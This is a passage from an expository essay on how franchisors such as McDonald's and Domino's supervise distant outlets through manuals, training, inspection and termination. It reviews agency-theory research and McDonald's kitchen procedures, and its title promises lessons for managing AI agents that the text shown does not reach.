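# Operations manuals and field inspection in franchise chains: how firms supervise outlets at a distance, and what this suggests for running many AI agents

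## How a franchise chain is organised and why supervising it is hard

In a franchise chain, most of the outlets (individual shops or restaurants) belong to independent owners, called franchisees. The company that owns the brand, the franchisor, licenses the brand and its method of doing business to franchisees, who pay to run one or more outlets. Franchising is especially common in fast food, and the best-known example is McDonald's.

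McDonald's had 45,356 restaurants in more than 100 countries at the end of 2025, according to its *Form 10-K* for that year, the annual report that companies listed in the United States file with the securities regulator. About 95 per cent were franchised. The company employed just over 150,000 people, including the staff of the restaurants it runs directly, while more than two million worked in franchised restaurants. It opened 2,276 restaurants during the year, roughly six a day, and aims to have 50,000 by the end of 2027.

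Most customers don't know or care who owns the restaurant they are in. A traveller stops at a McDonald's in a strange town because of meals eaten at other McDonald's, and a bad meal there will make the traveller think a little less of them all. The value of the brand therefore depends on what happens in tens of thousands of kitchens that nobody from head office sees on an ordinary day. In its filings, McDonald's warns shareholders that it cannot ensure that franchisees won't damage the brand, and that its remedies against them may be limited, costly or slow. Companies list every risk they can think of in such filings, so the warning alone proves little, but it does describe the structure of the business accurately.

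### What counts as a franchise

*Incentive and Strategic Contracting*, by the economists Lafontaine and Slade, distinguishes two common kinds of franchising. Traditional franchising links a producer to a reseller, as when a petrol station sells an oil company's fuel. In business-format franchising, the franchisor supplies a trademark, a marketing strategy and quality control, and the franchisee pays up-front fees and a royalty, a regular payment usually set as a percentage of sales. Traditional franchising brings in more sales revenue, but business-format franchising accounts for most outlets and jobs.

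How hard an outlet is to supervise depends mainly on where the product is made. Petrol reaches the station finished, while a hamburger is cooked at the outlet by someone the franchisor did not hire.

Under American law, a company that licenses its name to other businesses is a franchisor only if it also gives them significant help or exerts significant control over how they operate. The current federal test, as given in the International Franchise Association's *Basic Registration Disclosure* (2026), also requires that the company grant the use of its trademark and charge more than $615 in the first six months. According to Hall's *The "Significant Control or Assistance" Element*, significant control can include control over opening hours, production techniques, accounting practices or personnel policies, and significant help can include a training programme or a detailed operating manual.

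Product licensing is looser than franchising. McDonald's also earns money by letting other firms sell packaged consumer goods under its name. A brand owner can test such goods at the factory before they ship, but it can't do that with a meal cooked to order. The *Franchise Rule Compliance Guide* (2008), written by Federal Trade Commission staff, places single-trademark licences and employment outside the commission's Franchise Rule.

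At a company-owned outlet, the firm hires the manager, pays the bills and keeps the profit or bears the loss. McDonald's runs about one restaurant in twenty this way, partly to train its own people and refine its standards. It franchises 95 per cent of its American restaurants, 89 per cent of those in the markets it groups as "International Operated", and 99 per cent of those in the markets it leaves largely to licensees.

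The line between franchising and employment is harder for customers to see, because a franchisee's workers wear the brand's uniform. The Supreme Court of California had to draw it in *Patterson v. Domino's Pizza* (2014). A worker at a franchised pizza shop said that an assistant manager had sexually harassed her, and she sued Domino's as well as the shop's owner. The court found that Domino's was not her employer. Domino's set and enforced standards for the pizza, the delivery and the look of the shop, but the franchisee, Daniel Poff, decided whom to hire, how to supervise them and when to discipline them. Poff interviewed every applicant himself and deliberately kept Domino's out of hiring. A franchisor can therefore specify in detail how staff make a pizza without having direct authority over them.

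### Who pays and who owns

Under its conventional franchise, McDonald's generally owns the land and building or holds a long lease on them, which makes it the franchisee's landlord as well as its licensor. The franchisee pays for the equipment, signs, seating and décor. It also pays an initial fee, then rent and royalties set as a percentage of sales, with a minimum rent. Agreements generally run for 20 years, and the franchisee has to keep reinvesting in the restaurant over that time.

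In many countries the company uses a developmental licence instead. The licensee puts up all the capital, including the real estate, and the company takes a royalty and usually an initial fee. American franchisees sold $51.9 billion of food and drink in 2025, and the company's franchise revenue from them was $7.4 billion, or about 14 cents per dollar of sales. In the developmental licensed markets, sales were $35.3 billion and franchise revenue was $1.9 billion, or about 5 cents per dollar. Rent presumably accounts for most of the difference.

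Under both arrangements the franchisor's income depends on sales, while the franchisee keeps what remains after costs. An extra cleaner on the evening shift may bring in a few more customers over the year. The franchisor collects its percentage of what they spend and pays none of the cleaner's wages. The franchisee pays all the wages, and may reasonably decide that the floor is clean enough already. The two can therefore disagree about the proper standard for an outlet even when both are honest and the franchisee is competent and well-meaning.

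### Direct supervision and standardization

The management scholar Henry Mintzberg opens *Structure in Fives* with a potter, Ms. Raku, whose business outgrows her basement. She and her first assistant coordinate by talking. By the time seven people work in the studio, someone has tripped over a pail of glaze and a batch of planters has come out the wrong colour, so she appoints a studio manager. Mintzberg calls this direct supervision: one person takes responsibility for the work of others, gives them instructions and monitors what they do. Later the firm hires an analyst, who splits the work into assembly lines on which each person follows standard instructions. This is standardization, which coordinates the work when it is designed, before anyone starts it.

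Direct supervision needs close personal contact, which limits how many people one supervisor can handle. Older management writers put the maximum at six. Suppose McDonald's applied that rule to its outlets, with one supervisor for every six restaurant managers, another for every six supervisors, and so on up to a single chief. It would need about 9,000 supervisors in six layers. A company with 150,000 employees could perhaps manage that. Distance is a bigger obstacle than the number of supervisors, because each supervisor on the bottom layer would have six kitchens in six different places, all open at the same time, and could be in only one of them.

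Standardisation works better at a distance, and Mintzberg distinguishes three things an organisation can standardise. The first is the work process, as when a toy manufacturer packs assembly instructions for parents in the box. The second is the output, as when a passenger tells a taxi driver where to go and leaves the route to the driver. The third is the worker's skill. A surgeon and an anaesthetist can remove an appendix almost without speaking, because each knows from training what the other will do.

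The tools of a franchise chain fit this scheme fairly well. The operations manual standardizes the work process by setting out the franchisor's procedures for running an outlet, which the contract obliges the franchisee to follow. Sales and customer-satisfaction targets standardize outputs, and training standardizes skills.

Chains use all of these, though not equally. Mintzberg expects organisations to standardize the work process where tasks are simple and routine, as much of the work in a fast-food kitchen is. Output targets are useful because the figures are easy to collect; Domino's required its franchisees to buy a computer system through which it could track certain sales. But a restaurant can have an excellent week of sales while its refrigerator is several degrees too warm. Satisfaction scores come closer to what the franchisor wants to know, but they cover only what customers can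 notice. For anything in the kitchen that doesn't immediately affect sales or customer satisfaction, the franchisor has to prescribe the process and then find a way to check that outlets follow it.

Standardization never replaces supervision completely. Mintzberg points out that even in the most automated factory, machines break down and people fail to turn up, and somebody on the spot has to deal with it. In a franchise chain, that person is the franchisee or a manager the franchisee has hired. Domino's contract with Poff's company required the shop to be under Poff's direct, on-premises supervision at all times, and barred him from taking up another business without written consent. So the franchisor does get direct supervision at every outlet, but from a person with his own money at stake, who may not want exactly what the franchisor wants.

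### Manual, training, inspection, termination

A franchisor's system standards are all the requirements an outlet must meet, whether they come from the manual, its updates or the contract. The franchisor has four main instruments for holding outlets to these standards: the manual, training, inspection and termination. It writes down how to do the work in the manual, trains the franchisee, and sometimes the staff, to work that way, and inspects outlets to check whether they do. If a franchisee will not comply, the franchisor can threaten termination or carry it out, which takes the brand away from the franchisee.

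Poff's pizza shop met all four within a year. His company took over an existing Domino's outlet in Southern California in September 2008 and kept its 17 or 18 staff. The contract bound him to a Managers Reference Guide, which covered food handling, cash, sanitation, uniforms, signs, closing procedures and much else. He had to complete Domino's training himself before he could open, and a Domino's "area leader", Claudia Lee, gave him three days of guidance at the start. He was responsible for training the staff, although Domino's supplied orientation programmes on the shop's computer.

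Lee and Poff gave different accounts of how often she visited the shop. Lee had the job that many chains call field consultant, which involves visiting outlets to inspect and advise them. She testified that she came every two weeks and also ordered by telephone to check the food and service. Poff said he did not see her often because she had a large area to cover. Other inspectors came four times during the year, and he recalled Domino's using anonymous callers twice. The inspectors rated the shop on customer orders, food preparation, packaging, uniforms and cleanliness.

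Even on Lee's account, most of the shop's work went unobserved. If the shop is open twelve hours a day, a two-hour visit every fortnight covers a little over one per cent of its opening hours, and the staff know the visitor is there. With an anonymous call, the staff don't know they are being checked, but the caller cannot see into the kitchen.

Even so small a sample can influence a franchisee because he could lose his business. Poff felt that he always had to say yes to Lee, and assumed that a franchisee who did not "play ball" with the area leader might find himself out of business, though he also thought that area leaders were trying to be helpful. In 2009 Domino's sent letters about unapproved products, deliveries outside his territory, missing financial records and unpaid royalties and fees. It then declared his company in default, and the contract ended that July. Only the first two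 complaints concerned how he ran the shop day to day. The others were about money and information, and Domino's could detect unpaid royalties without visiting the shop.

### Monitoring cost, residual claimants and free riding

Economists have names for the problems this arrangement solves and for those it leaves. The most basic is monitoring cost, which in a chain is what the franchisor spends to find out how an outlet is being run. If parents want to know whether the babysitter puts the children to bed at eight, they can come home early or buy a camera, and their monitoring cost is the lost evening or the price of the camera. A franchisor's monitoring cost consists of inspectors' salaries, travel and time, and it rises with every outlet that is far from the others.

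Much of the economic case for franchising an outlet rather than owning it is that people need less supervision when they keep the proceeds. A residual claimant is the person who keeps what is left of a business's income after everyone else has been paid, such as a market stall owner who pays for the fruit, the pitch and a helper and takes home the rest. Lafontaine and Slade put the residual claimant, who bears all the risk, at one end of a scale and the salaried employee, whose pay doesn't depend on sales, at the other. A franchisee is well towards the residual claimant's end, but not quite at it, because part of every sale goes to the franchisor. If customers walk out because the queue is too long, a salaried manager loses nothing that evening, but a franchisee loses money and so has a reason to shorten the queue even without an inspector.

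The same incentive works less well for quality. A franchisee can free ride by lowering quality to save money, because part of the harm falls on the rest of the chain. Suppose a franchisee saves $50 a week by keeping the frying oil a few days too long. Disappointed customers then spend $200 a week less across the chain, but only $30 of that would have been profit at this outlet. The franchisee is $20 a week better off, and the other outlets and the franchisor bear the rest of the loss.

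The temptation to let quality slip is stronger when customers rarely return. If an outlet depends on local regulars, it will itself lose most of the business that bad food drives away, so its owner has good reason to change the frying oil. Few diners return to the same restaurant beside a motorway exit, so nearly all the harm falls on the chain's other outlets. The owner there may work longer hours than anyone else in the chain, but an inspector would still have good reason to check the fryer.

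## Monitoring costs and the choice between owning and franchising an outlet

A franchisor that worries about a motorway restaurant reusing old frying oil can send an inspector, or it can own the restaurant and employ a salaried manager. The manager doesn't profit from reusing oil, but he also gains little from keeping the queue short, so the company still has to monitor his effort. Economists see the choice between owning and franchising an outlet largely as a question of which operator costs less to supervise.

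### The agency argument

Economists call both arrangements agency relationships. *A strategic look at the organizational form of franchising* (2009) explains that in such a relationship one party, the principal, delegates authority to another, the agent, whose goals differ from its own. The principal then has to spend money to make sure the agent acts in its interest. Here the franchisor is the principal, and whoever runs the outlet is the agent.

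The argument for franchising is that an operator who owns the outlet needs less supervision. An outlet earns more when its operator trains the staff properly, checks deliveries and comes in when someone is ill, but this work is tiring and head office sees very little of it. A manager on a fixed salary will probably do less of it than the company would like unless somebody is watching. A franchisee keeps the profit left after expenses and fees, and so has a reason to do the work unwatched.

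Any of these steps can fail. Some managers work hard out of pride or hope of promotion. A franchisee with twenty restaurants has to hire managers, and then has the same problem supervising them that the franchisor would have. The most serious weakness is free riding, because a franchisee keeps only his own outlet's profit, not the chain's.

Lafontaine and Slade express the argument in a small model. The operator receives a fixed sum plus a share α of sales. Effort raises sales but is a burden to the operator, who works harder when α is larger. A larger share also exposes him to more luck, such as roadworks outside the door. If r measures his dislike of risk and σ² is the variance of sales due to luck, the best share is 1/(1 + rσ²). This share is 1 when there is no risk and 1/2 when rσ² equals 1.

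Hardly any chains set a different share for each outlet, though in principle they could. Of 130 American franchisors that answered a survey reported in *The Evolution of Ownership Patterns in Franchise Systems* (Lafontaine and Kaufmann, 1994), 97 per cent offered all new franchisees the same contract at any given time. A chain's real decision about a particular outlet is whether to franchise it at all, and most of the research is about that decision.

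In all but two of the studies that Lafontaine and Slade collected, more risk went with more franchising. The model predicts the opposite, that chains will keep risky outlets for themselves, because a salary protects a manager from bad luck. Lafontaine and Slade suspect that franchising itself causes some of the variation in sales, because franchisees respond more to local conditions than managers do.

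### A worked example

Suppose an operator's effort, e, adds 100,000e dollars a year to the chain's profit and costs the operator the equivalent of 50,000e² dollars. Their combined gain is largest at e = 1, where the effort adds $100,000 in profit and costs $50,000, leaving $50,000.

A franchisee keeps 95 per cent of the gain at his own outlet, but a fraction f of the total gain goes to other outlets, because customers think better of the brand. He weighs a gain of 0.95(1 − f) × 100,000e against an effort cost of 50,000e², and chooses e = 0.95(1 − f). A monitored manager works at e = 1, for a salary that compensates him for the effort. The franchisee's lower effort therefore costs the chain 50,000(1 − e)², where e is the franchisee's effort, and owning the outlet pays if monitoring a manager costs less than this.

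| Share of the gain that falls on other outlets (f) | Franchisee's effort (e) | Gain left after the cost of effort | Owning pays if monitoring costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | $49,875 | $125 |
| 0.1 | 0.855 | about $48,950 | about $1,050 |
| 0.3 | 0.665 | about $44,400 | about $5,600 |
| 0.6 | 0.38 | about $30,800 | about $19,200 |

When f is 0.1, as it might be for a restaurant with mostly local regulars, even monthly visits at $100 each would cost too much. When f is 0.6, the company could afford a $350 visit every week. Owning the outlet without monitoring it is the worst choice, because a manager who gains nothing from effort makes none, and the whole $50,000 is lost.

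The example assumes that the franchisor can collect its share of the gain through an up-front fee, and so cares about the total. But Lafontaine and Slade found that actual fees mostly cover the expense of setting up the franchisee.

The franchisor can also keep the outlet franchised and make the contract too valuable for the franchisee to risk losing. With f at 0.6, a franchisee who works as hard as the chain would like is about $19,200 a year worse off than one who chooses his own level of effort. If inspections catch a slack franchisee in one year out of four, the franchise has to be worth about $77,000 more to him than his next best option before the threat of termination will make him work that hard. With f at 0.1, about $4,200 is enough. In *Economics of Franchise Contracts*, Klein argues that franchisors own outlets where this premium would have to be large. He also argues that they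 do not ask for a large lump sum at the start because it would make a poor franchisee harder to remove.

### Whether distance weakens supervision

Ray Kroc, who built up the McDonald's chain, recalled watching one of its restaurants through binoculars from his house. Giroud, an economist who studies how firms run distant plants, quotes this recollection. Monitoring that restaurant cost almost nothing, but someone had to travel to monitor the others.

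Giroud used new airline routes in the United States between 1977 and 2005 to measure how travel time affects supervision. According to his summary, *"Location, location, location" applies within companies too*, investment in a plant rose by 8 to 9 per cent after a direct flight linked its city to the firm's headquarters, and productivity rose by 1.3 to 1.4 per cent. The gains appeared only where the new route saved at least two hours on the round trip. The plants had not moved, so the result can't come from firms putting their best plants close to home. The productivity gain is modest, however, and the study covered factories, so the result may not apply to restaurants.

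Kalnins and Lafontaine (2013), in *Too Far Away?*, studied a situation closer to that of a chain. They measured how far more than 1.7 million Texan establishments that collected sales tax were from their owners' headquarters. They estimate that an establishment 100 miles from headquarters has a closure rate roughly 20 to 25 per cent higher than one 10 miles away, and a chance of lasting three years about six percentage points lower. Among 1,307 McDonald's restaurants in the data, the estimated closure rate is about 16 per cent higher at 100 miles than at 10.

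Owners may put weaker outlets in remote places, which would produce the same pattern even without a failure of supervision. When Kalnins and Lafontaine tried to correct for this statistically, the effect on survival became slightly larger. They also found that hotels took in less revenue per room when the owner's headquarters moved farther away or a more distant owner bought them. They attributed this both to difficulty with monitoring and to distant owners knowing less about local conditions, which are hard to separate.

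In this study, "headquarters" means the owner's headquarters. For a franchised restaurant, this is the franchisee's office, which may be in the next town or three counties away. Franchising therefore avoids the problem of distance only if the franchisee is nearby.

Chauvin (2026) found a similar pattern in Brazil. Firms were less likely to open branches far from headquarters, and distant branches were smaller and closed sooner. Distant branches also had more professionals and managers on site, possibly because a firm prefers to send someone it trusts when it cannot visit often.

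### Whether chains franchise the distant outlets

If distance makes salaried managers harder to monitor, chains should franchise their distant outlets and own the nearby ones. Lafontaine and Slade report that Brickley and Dark (1987) tested this on a selection of franchising firms and found that outlets farther from their monitoring office were significantly more likely to be franchised.

Later studies mostly agree. Minkler (1990) found the same for Taco Bell restaurants in northern California and western Nevada, although the number of other Taco Bells within five miles made no significant difference. Lafontaine (1992) compared business-format franchisors from all sectors and found that those operating in more states franchised a larger share of their outlets. Lafontaine and Slade's tables give the direction and statistical significance of each result but omit its size, so they show that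 chains respond to distance but not how strongly.

Firms seem to reason the same way abroad. *Control Modes in International Service Operations* found that service firms franchised more where geographical and cultural distance made foreign operations more expensive to monitor. McDonald's reliance on licensees in many countries is consistent with this, though the licensees' capital may be just as important to the company.

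### Observing effort and observing sales

For some years, research findings on monitoring seemed contradictory. Brickley and Dark expected firms to franchise where monitoring is costly, while Anderson and Schmittlein (1984), who studied sales forces in the electronics industry, expected firms to use their own employees where performance is hard to monitor. Both pairs of researchers found evidence for their view.

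Lafontaine and Slade resolved this by pointing out that the two pairs of researchers meant different things by monitoring. A franchisor can learn about an operator's effort by visiting, testing the food and looking at the floor, or it can infer the effort from sales figures. Both kinds of evidence are unreliable to some degree, and a sensible franchisor relies more on the more reliable one.

A restaurant in a remote valley might serve the same customers every week. Visiting it takes a day, but its sales are a good guide to how well it is run, so it makes sense to franchise it and let the operator earn a living from those sales. A kiosk in a stadium near head office is easy to inspect, but its sales depend almost entirely on who is playing. A franchisee would bear that risk, so a supervised manager on a salary is the better choice.

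The mathematics is short. Let σ₁² be the variance of the luck in sales and σ₂² the variance of the error in direct inspection, and suppose the two are unrelated. The best share of sales to give the operator is then

1 / (1 + rσ₁² + σ₁²/σ₂²).

If r and both variances equal 1, the share is one third. Quadrupling the variance of inspection raises it to 0.44, while quadrupling the variance of sales lowers it to 0.11. A chain is therefore more inclined to franchise an outlet when effort is hard to observe directly, and to own it when effort is hard to infer from sales. By the same reasoning, chains should favour ownership more when better roads or monitoring software make inspection cheaper.

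Studies of sales forces fit this account. John and Weitz (1988) found that industrial firms relied more on their own salespeople when a sale took a long time to complete, which made it hard to tell whose work had brought it about.

### Looking for free riding

The agency argument also implies that chains should own outlets with few repeat customers, where free riding is most tempting. Brickley and Dark found that chains in industries with little repeat business did franchise less, as expected. But contrary to the prediction, among individual outlets of 36 franchising firms, those beside highways were significantly more likely to be franchised.

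Norton (1988) found more franchising of motels in American states with more tourism, which is again the opposite of what the theory predicts. Minkler found that Taco Bells on highways were more likely to be company-owned, but the difference was not statistically significant. Lafontaine and Slade conclude that the studies as a whole do not support this part of the theory.

Franchisors may have found cheaper ways to limit free riding than owning the outlet. They can require franchisees to buy from approved suppliers, which makes it harder to save money by using cheaper meat. Brickley (1999) found that franchisors more often restricted absentee ownership and required contributions to advertising where the potential for free riding was high. A highway restaurant may also be a long drive from head office. The cost of visiting it then favours franchising, even though its lack of regular customers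 favours ownership.

All these studies look at who owns the outlet and infer the behaviour the chain was worried about. In *Reputational Incentives for Restaurant Hygiene*, Jin and Leslie examined the behaviour itself, using all of the more than 127,000 hygiene inspections of 24,304 restaurants in Los Angeles County from July 1995 to December 1998. Inspectors marked each restaurant out of 100, taking off five points for food at the wrong temperature and three for signs of cockroaches.

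Until January 1998, customers rarely saw the scores. That month, after a television station had filmed filthy kitchens with a hidden camera, the county began issuing letter grades for restaurants to display in the window. This gave Jin and Leslie a way to separate free riding from other differences between franchised and company-owned outlets. If franchisees had been skimping on hygiene because they could rely on the chain's reputation, they should improve more than company-owned outlets once each restaurant displayed its own grade.

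Before the grades, franchised outlets scored about one point lower on average than company-owned ones, or 0.6 to 0.7 points lower after allowing for other differences between restaurants. Afterwards the difference was negligible. At Burger King the gap was much wider, and it fell from 4.89 points before the grades to 0.1 points afterwards.

This is good evidence that free riding exists, and fairly good evidence that it was small in most chains. Two inspections of the same restaurant differed by 8.8 points on average, so nobody could detect a one-point gap from a single report. The average score for all restaurants rose far more than that when the grades were introduced, from about 77 points to about 90. Before the grades, chain restaurants scored 3.7 points higher than comparable independent ones, so although franchisees may have cut corners and relied on the brand's reputation, on average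 they still kept cleaner kitchens than independent restaurants did.

The evidence from restaurants that changed hands before 1998 is mixed. When 34 franchised outlets became company-owned, their average score rose from 79.6 to 80.9, as the theory predicts. But when 20 company-owned outlets went to franchisees, their average rose too, from 78.9 to 83.2. Jin and Leslie suggest that any new owner tends to tidy up at first. With so few cases it is hard to be sure.

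Chains could have used the county's scores to check on their franchisees at almost no cost, but the franchisees and chain managers Jin and Leslie asked said they relied on their own monitoring instead. Each county inspects differently, which may have made the scores hard to compare across a national chain.

### A royalty on sales

Even without free riding, a royalty on sales can set franchisor and franchisee at odds, for example over a discount. Suppose the royalty is 5 per cent and a half-price offer brings in an extra $1,000 a week in sales while adding $980 to the outlet's costs. Together they gain $20, but the franchisor receives $50 and the franchisee loses $30. If the extra costs are $1,020, the offer loses money overall and the franchisor still receives $50. Franchisees usually set their own prices, as Lafontaine and Slade note, so the franchisor may not get the discount it wants.

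The franchisor does decide where to put new outlets, and the conflict can be expensive there. Asia Travel Tips, a travel news site, reported on a study by Kalnins of 1,315 hotels over a decade. When another franchised hotel of the same brand opened nearby, an existing hotel of average size lost $7,360 of revenue a quarter, or 2.7 per cent. At a royalty of 5 per cent, the franchisor loses $368 a quarter from the existing hotel but collects more than $13,000 from the new one, if the new one earns as much as the average hotel.

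A royalty on sales also weakens the franchisee's incentive to work by more than its rate suggests. If $100 of extra sales leaves $20 after costs, a 5 per cent royalty takes $5, a quarter of that gain. In the worked example, with f at 0.1, a franchisee who kept 75 per cent of the gain would cut his effort from 0.855 to 0.675. Owning the outlet would then be more profitable for the firm than franchising it if monitoring cost less than about $5,300.

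A fixed annual fee would avoid all this, but it would leave the franchisor with little reason to advertise, train people or discipline a neighboring franchisee whose dirty restaurant is driving customers away. Lafontaine and Slade's model allows for effort on both sides, and the franchisor's share grows with the importance of its own work. Their review supports this. For example, Lafontaine (1992) found that chains that gave more weeks of training franchised fewer of their outlets. Sharing profit instead of sales would remove the quarrel over discounts, but profit is easier to hide, because a franchisee can inflate expenses by, for instance, putting a relative on the payroll.

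### Lack of capital and managers

In 1969, Oxenfeldt and Kelly proposed a simpler explanation of why chains franchise. A young chain wants to expand before its rivals do, but it has little money and few experienced managers, and franchisees bring both. On this view, the company would rather own every outlet, and will open or buy its own once it can.

Rubin objected in 1978 that selling single outlets is a poor way to raise money. An investor would rather own a small share of a hundred restaurants than all of one, which might fail, and should therefore accept a lower return on the shares. Lafontaine replied that shareholders would also worry that the hundred managers had little reason to work hard, and might demand a higher return to compensate. If so, franchisees could be the cheaper source of capital because of the incentives that the agency argument describes, and the capital and agency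 explanations conflict less than they seem to.

Lafontaine and Kaufmann's survey of 130 franchisors compared two explanations for franchising, lack of capital and incentives. Mature franchisors should want to own nearly all their outlets if chains franchise only because they lack capital, and almost none if they franchise only for the incentives. None of the 130 wanted to own every outlet, and 23 per cent wanted to own none. Most preferred to own a small share, partly because lessons from each kind of outlet help in running the other.

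Some of the answers supported the capital explanation. Subsidiaries of larger corporations, which presumably had easier access to money, owned a larger share of their outlets than other chains did. For a young chain, the difference was about 19 percentage points. Across chains of different ages, the company-owned share fell at first and rose after about 16 years. But of the 76 franchisors that reported a change over their own history, only one described that pattern, while 40 said the share had only fallen. Neither result is decisive, because large, well-known chains were more likely to answer the survey and the answers about history relied on memory.

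In all but two of the studies that Lafontaine and Slade collected, chains were more likely to own their larger outlets. If chains franchised because they were short of money, they should be keenest to franchise these outlets, which cost more to build. One possible reason they don't is that few franchisees can afford a big hotel. Lafontaine and Slade's explanation is that a franchisee who could afford one would have too much of his wealth at risk in one place.

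## The McDonald's operations manual and Hamburger University

A franchisee who has put his savings into a restaurant has good reason to run it well, but he may not know how long to cook a hamburger. He also has no particular reason to cook it exactly as the franchisee in the next town does. Since the 1950s McDonald's has dealt with both problems by working out one way to do each job, writing it down and teaching it.

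### How the manual came about

McDonald's began standardizing its methods before it had an operations manual. The brothers who founded McDonald's cut their menu to nine items and divided up the kitchen work before Ray Kroc became involved. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, their grill operators only grilled, while other workers dressed the buns, drew drinks or took orders. Every hamburger came with ketchup, mustard and pickles, and the customer could choose only whether to have cheese.

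Kroc, who began franchising the system in 1955, went over each step again. RealClearHistory's *McDonald's* (2019) describes how he split the labour into parts and kept adjusting them until the whole ran smoothly. For example, the buns arrived only partly sliced, and the griddle workers lost time separating and cutting them. Kroc and his associates switched to buns the bakery had sliced all the way through.

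At first franchisees got much less than a full manual. A December 1955 contract for a restaurant in Urbana, Illinois, gave the franchisees building plans, an equipment layout, food formulas, inventory charts and a list of business practices. They could send two people to an existing restaurant for a week's training, and McDonald's would send them one experienced person for one 48-hour week. Three of the four men who signed had no experience in the food business.

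Fred Turner wrote McDonald's first operating and training manual in 1958. He had answered an advertisement for franchises two years earlier, as a 23-year-old college dropout, and worked the counter at Kroc's restaurant in Des Plaines, Illinois, while he looked for a site of his own. The company hired him, and he took charge of operations and training, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fred L. Turner dies at 80; former McDonald's chief executive* (2013).

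Turner's rules were detailed enough to limit the thickness of french fries to 0.28 inches, about seven millimetres. The Los Angeles Times also gives a limit of six patties on the grill, but this is probably a mistake for six rows. Penman's 1997 newspaper article *Judgment day for McDonald's* cites a company manual under which grill workers laid out six rows of patties, moving from left to right. They turned the third row first, then the fourth, fifth and sixth, and then the first two, presumably because those cooked more slowly. A worker who followed this order didn't have to know the reason for it or check whether each patty was ready.

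The single manual has since grown into several documents. By 2013 the American franchise agreement, part of McDonald's *Franchise Disclosure Document*, referred to "business manuals" that covered operating procedures, inventory control, bookkeeping, business practices, and management and advertising policies. Franchisees had to use only these methods and adopt any changes McDonald's made later. British restaurants in the early 1990s also had a booklet of cooking times, a file of training material and a maintenance calendar that said how many minutes each cleaning task should take. The Daily Herald reported that a lawyer in an American labour case cited a manual with target speeds, including 20 to 25 seconds for taking an order. Barry Klein (2013), who worked with Turner, writes in *Late McDonald's CEO Fred Turner* that Turner's manual was already the company's "bible" when they worked together.

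### A hamburger from delivery to counter

The agreement treats the manuals as trade secrets, so much of what outsiders know about them comes from the courts. McDonald's sued two London environmentalists, Helen Steel and Dave Morris, for libel over a leaflet that attacked the company. During the trial, which ran from 1994 to 1996, its managers had to describe their kitchens in detail. John Atherton, a training officer at the British company, set out the rules for handling beef in a written statement of January 1994, available as *Proof of Evidence* on McSpotlight, a campaign website that collected documents from the trial. Another company witness gave the cooking times and temperatures in testimony transcribed in McSpotlight's *Day 094* (1995). Vanderbilt University's *McDonald's*, a teaching case by M. Eric Johnson, describes how workers assembled and held the sandwich before 2000.

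Together these accounts give the rules for an ordinary hamburger, made with a patty weighing a tenth of a pound:

| Step | Rule |
|---|---|
| Main freezer | Keep patties between −18°C and −23°C, use the oldest boxes first, and discard patties past their shelf life |
| Freezer beside the grill | Keep patties at the same temperature, and discard any that nobody has cooked within two hours |
| Grill | Cook from frozen for about 40 seconds, with the lower plate at about 350°F (177°C) and the upper plate at 425 to 450°F (218 to 232°C) |
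| Temperature check | Make sure that a sample patty is at least 155°F (68°C) inside, 25 seconds after it leaves the grill |
| Bun | Toast the top half first, then dress it with measured doses of sauce, and pickles and onions by hand, while the bottom half toasts |
| Holding bin | Sell the wrapped hamburger within 10 minutes or discard it |

Methods varied somewhat between restaurants. Most British kitchens had two-sided "clamshell" grills by 1990, while workers in the kitchens Johnson describes still seared each side of the patty by hand.

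McDonald's designed its temperature check by measuring how fast patties cool, because a worker can't put a thermometer into a patty inside a closed grill. The company wanted every patty to spend at least 15 seconds at 155°F. If a regular patty is still at 155°F after 25 seconds, or a quarter-pound patty after 60, it must have met that standard on the grill. In Britain the minimum was 70°C, and if a patty was cooler, staff had to stop serving from that grill until they found the cause, according to testimony in McSpotlight's *Day 100* (1995).

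The witness who gave the 40-second figure explained that McDonald's fixes the temperature the meat must reach, and that restaurants adjust the cooking time because the electricity supply, equipment and patties vary. In Mintzberg's terms, the company standardizes the output at this step and leaves part of the process to the restaurant.

McDonald's also revised the rules after things went wrong. In January 1991, customers in Preston, in the north of England, fell ill after eating undercooked hamburgers contaminated with E. coli. Afterwards, restaurants had to check the accuracy of their grills every day instead of every week. The company also lengthened its cooking times, which it had already raised by a few seconds. The judge in the libel case thought the company simply wanted a greater margin of safety, and he did not take the longer times as proof that the old ones were unsafe (Bell, 1997,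 *Justice Bell's Verdict*).

McDonald's now has its Quarter Pounder patties delivered and stored at 40°F (4°C) or below and cooked to 175°F (79°C), according to a summary of food safety measures from McDonald's. The cooking temperature is higher than it was in 1995, so a franchisee still following the 1995 figures would undercook the patties.

### Equipment that leaves less to judgement

A written rule works only if people follow it when they are busy, and McDonald's has often preferred to build the rule into a machine. Theodore Levitt, who taught at Harvard, used the company as his main example in a 1972 *Harvard Business Review* article. A book on logistics later reprinted it as Levitt (2012), *Production-Line Approach to Service*. He argued that managers who wanted better service usually tried to improve the person performing the task, when they should have redesigned the task. He wrote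 that "discretion is the enemy of order, standardization and quality," and described a McDonald's restaurant as a kind of machine that produces a standard result and leaves its attendants little discretion.

In the kitchen, for example, a metered pump dispenses the ketchup. Staff once filled the containers of fries with metal tongs, which were awkward to use, so McDonald's engineers designed a V-shaped aluminium scoop that is faster and lines up the fries neatly. Clamshell grills cook both sides of a patty at once for a preset time, and on later models the upper plate lifts by itself when the time is up. The grills described in Taylor Company's *McDonald's C842 User manual* (2010) can detect which product is on the plate and choose the settings.

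All this makes monitoring much easier. A field consultant who visits once a fortnight sees only a few batches of hamburgers, but the timer controls every batch. It also means that the cook doesn't have to judge when a patty is safe to eat. That is hard to judge because mincing spreads bacteria from the surface of the meat into the middle, and the outside of a patty is a poor guide to the temperature there. Bell noted that McDonald's, unlike most commercial and home kitchens, did not leave this to the cook's judgement.

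But equipment prevents only the mistakes its designers anticipated. In McSpotlight's *Day 209* (1996), a former worker testified that when two patties overlapped on a clamshell grill, the upper plate could not press down properly, so the whole batch cooked at the wrong pressure. The 40-second cooking time left little room for error, and the timer would have sounded as usual. Bell also heard about a worker who lifted the wrong basket of Chicken McNuggets out of the fryer, probably in the lunchtime rush, and served them undercooked. He had no doubt that workers sometimes put too many patties on the grill when a restaurant was busy or short of staff, though he found no sign that this was common.

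McDonald's therefore still needs written rules for using the machines. In a 2011 manual for its McDonald's grills, the manufacturer Garland tells workers to lay the patties two at a time, from front to back and right to left, and to follow this procedure exactly.

Handwashing is harder to mechanise. At one Chicago-area restaurant, a buzzer sounds every hour, and the shift manager can't turn it off until every employee has washed, according to testimony in Law360's *McDonald's Managers Say Workers Get Virus Safety Training*. The buzzer makes the rule hard to forget, but it presumably can't detect who has washed, so a manager in a hurry could still turn it off early.

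### Scripts at the counter

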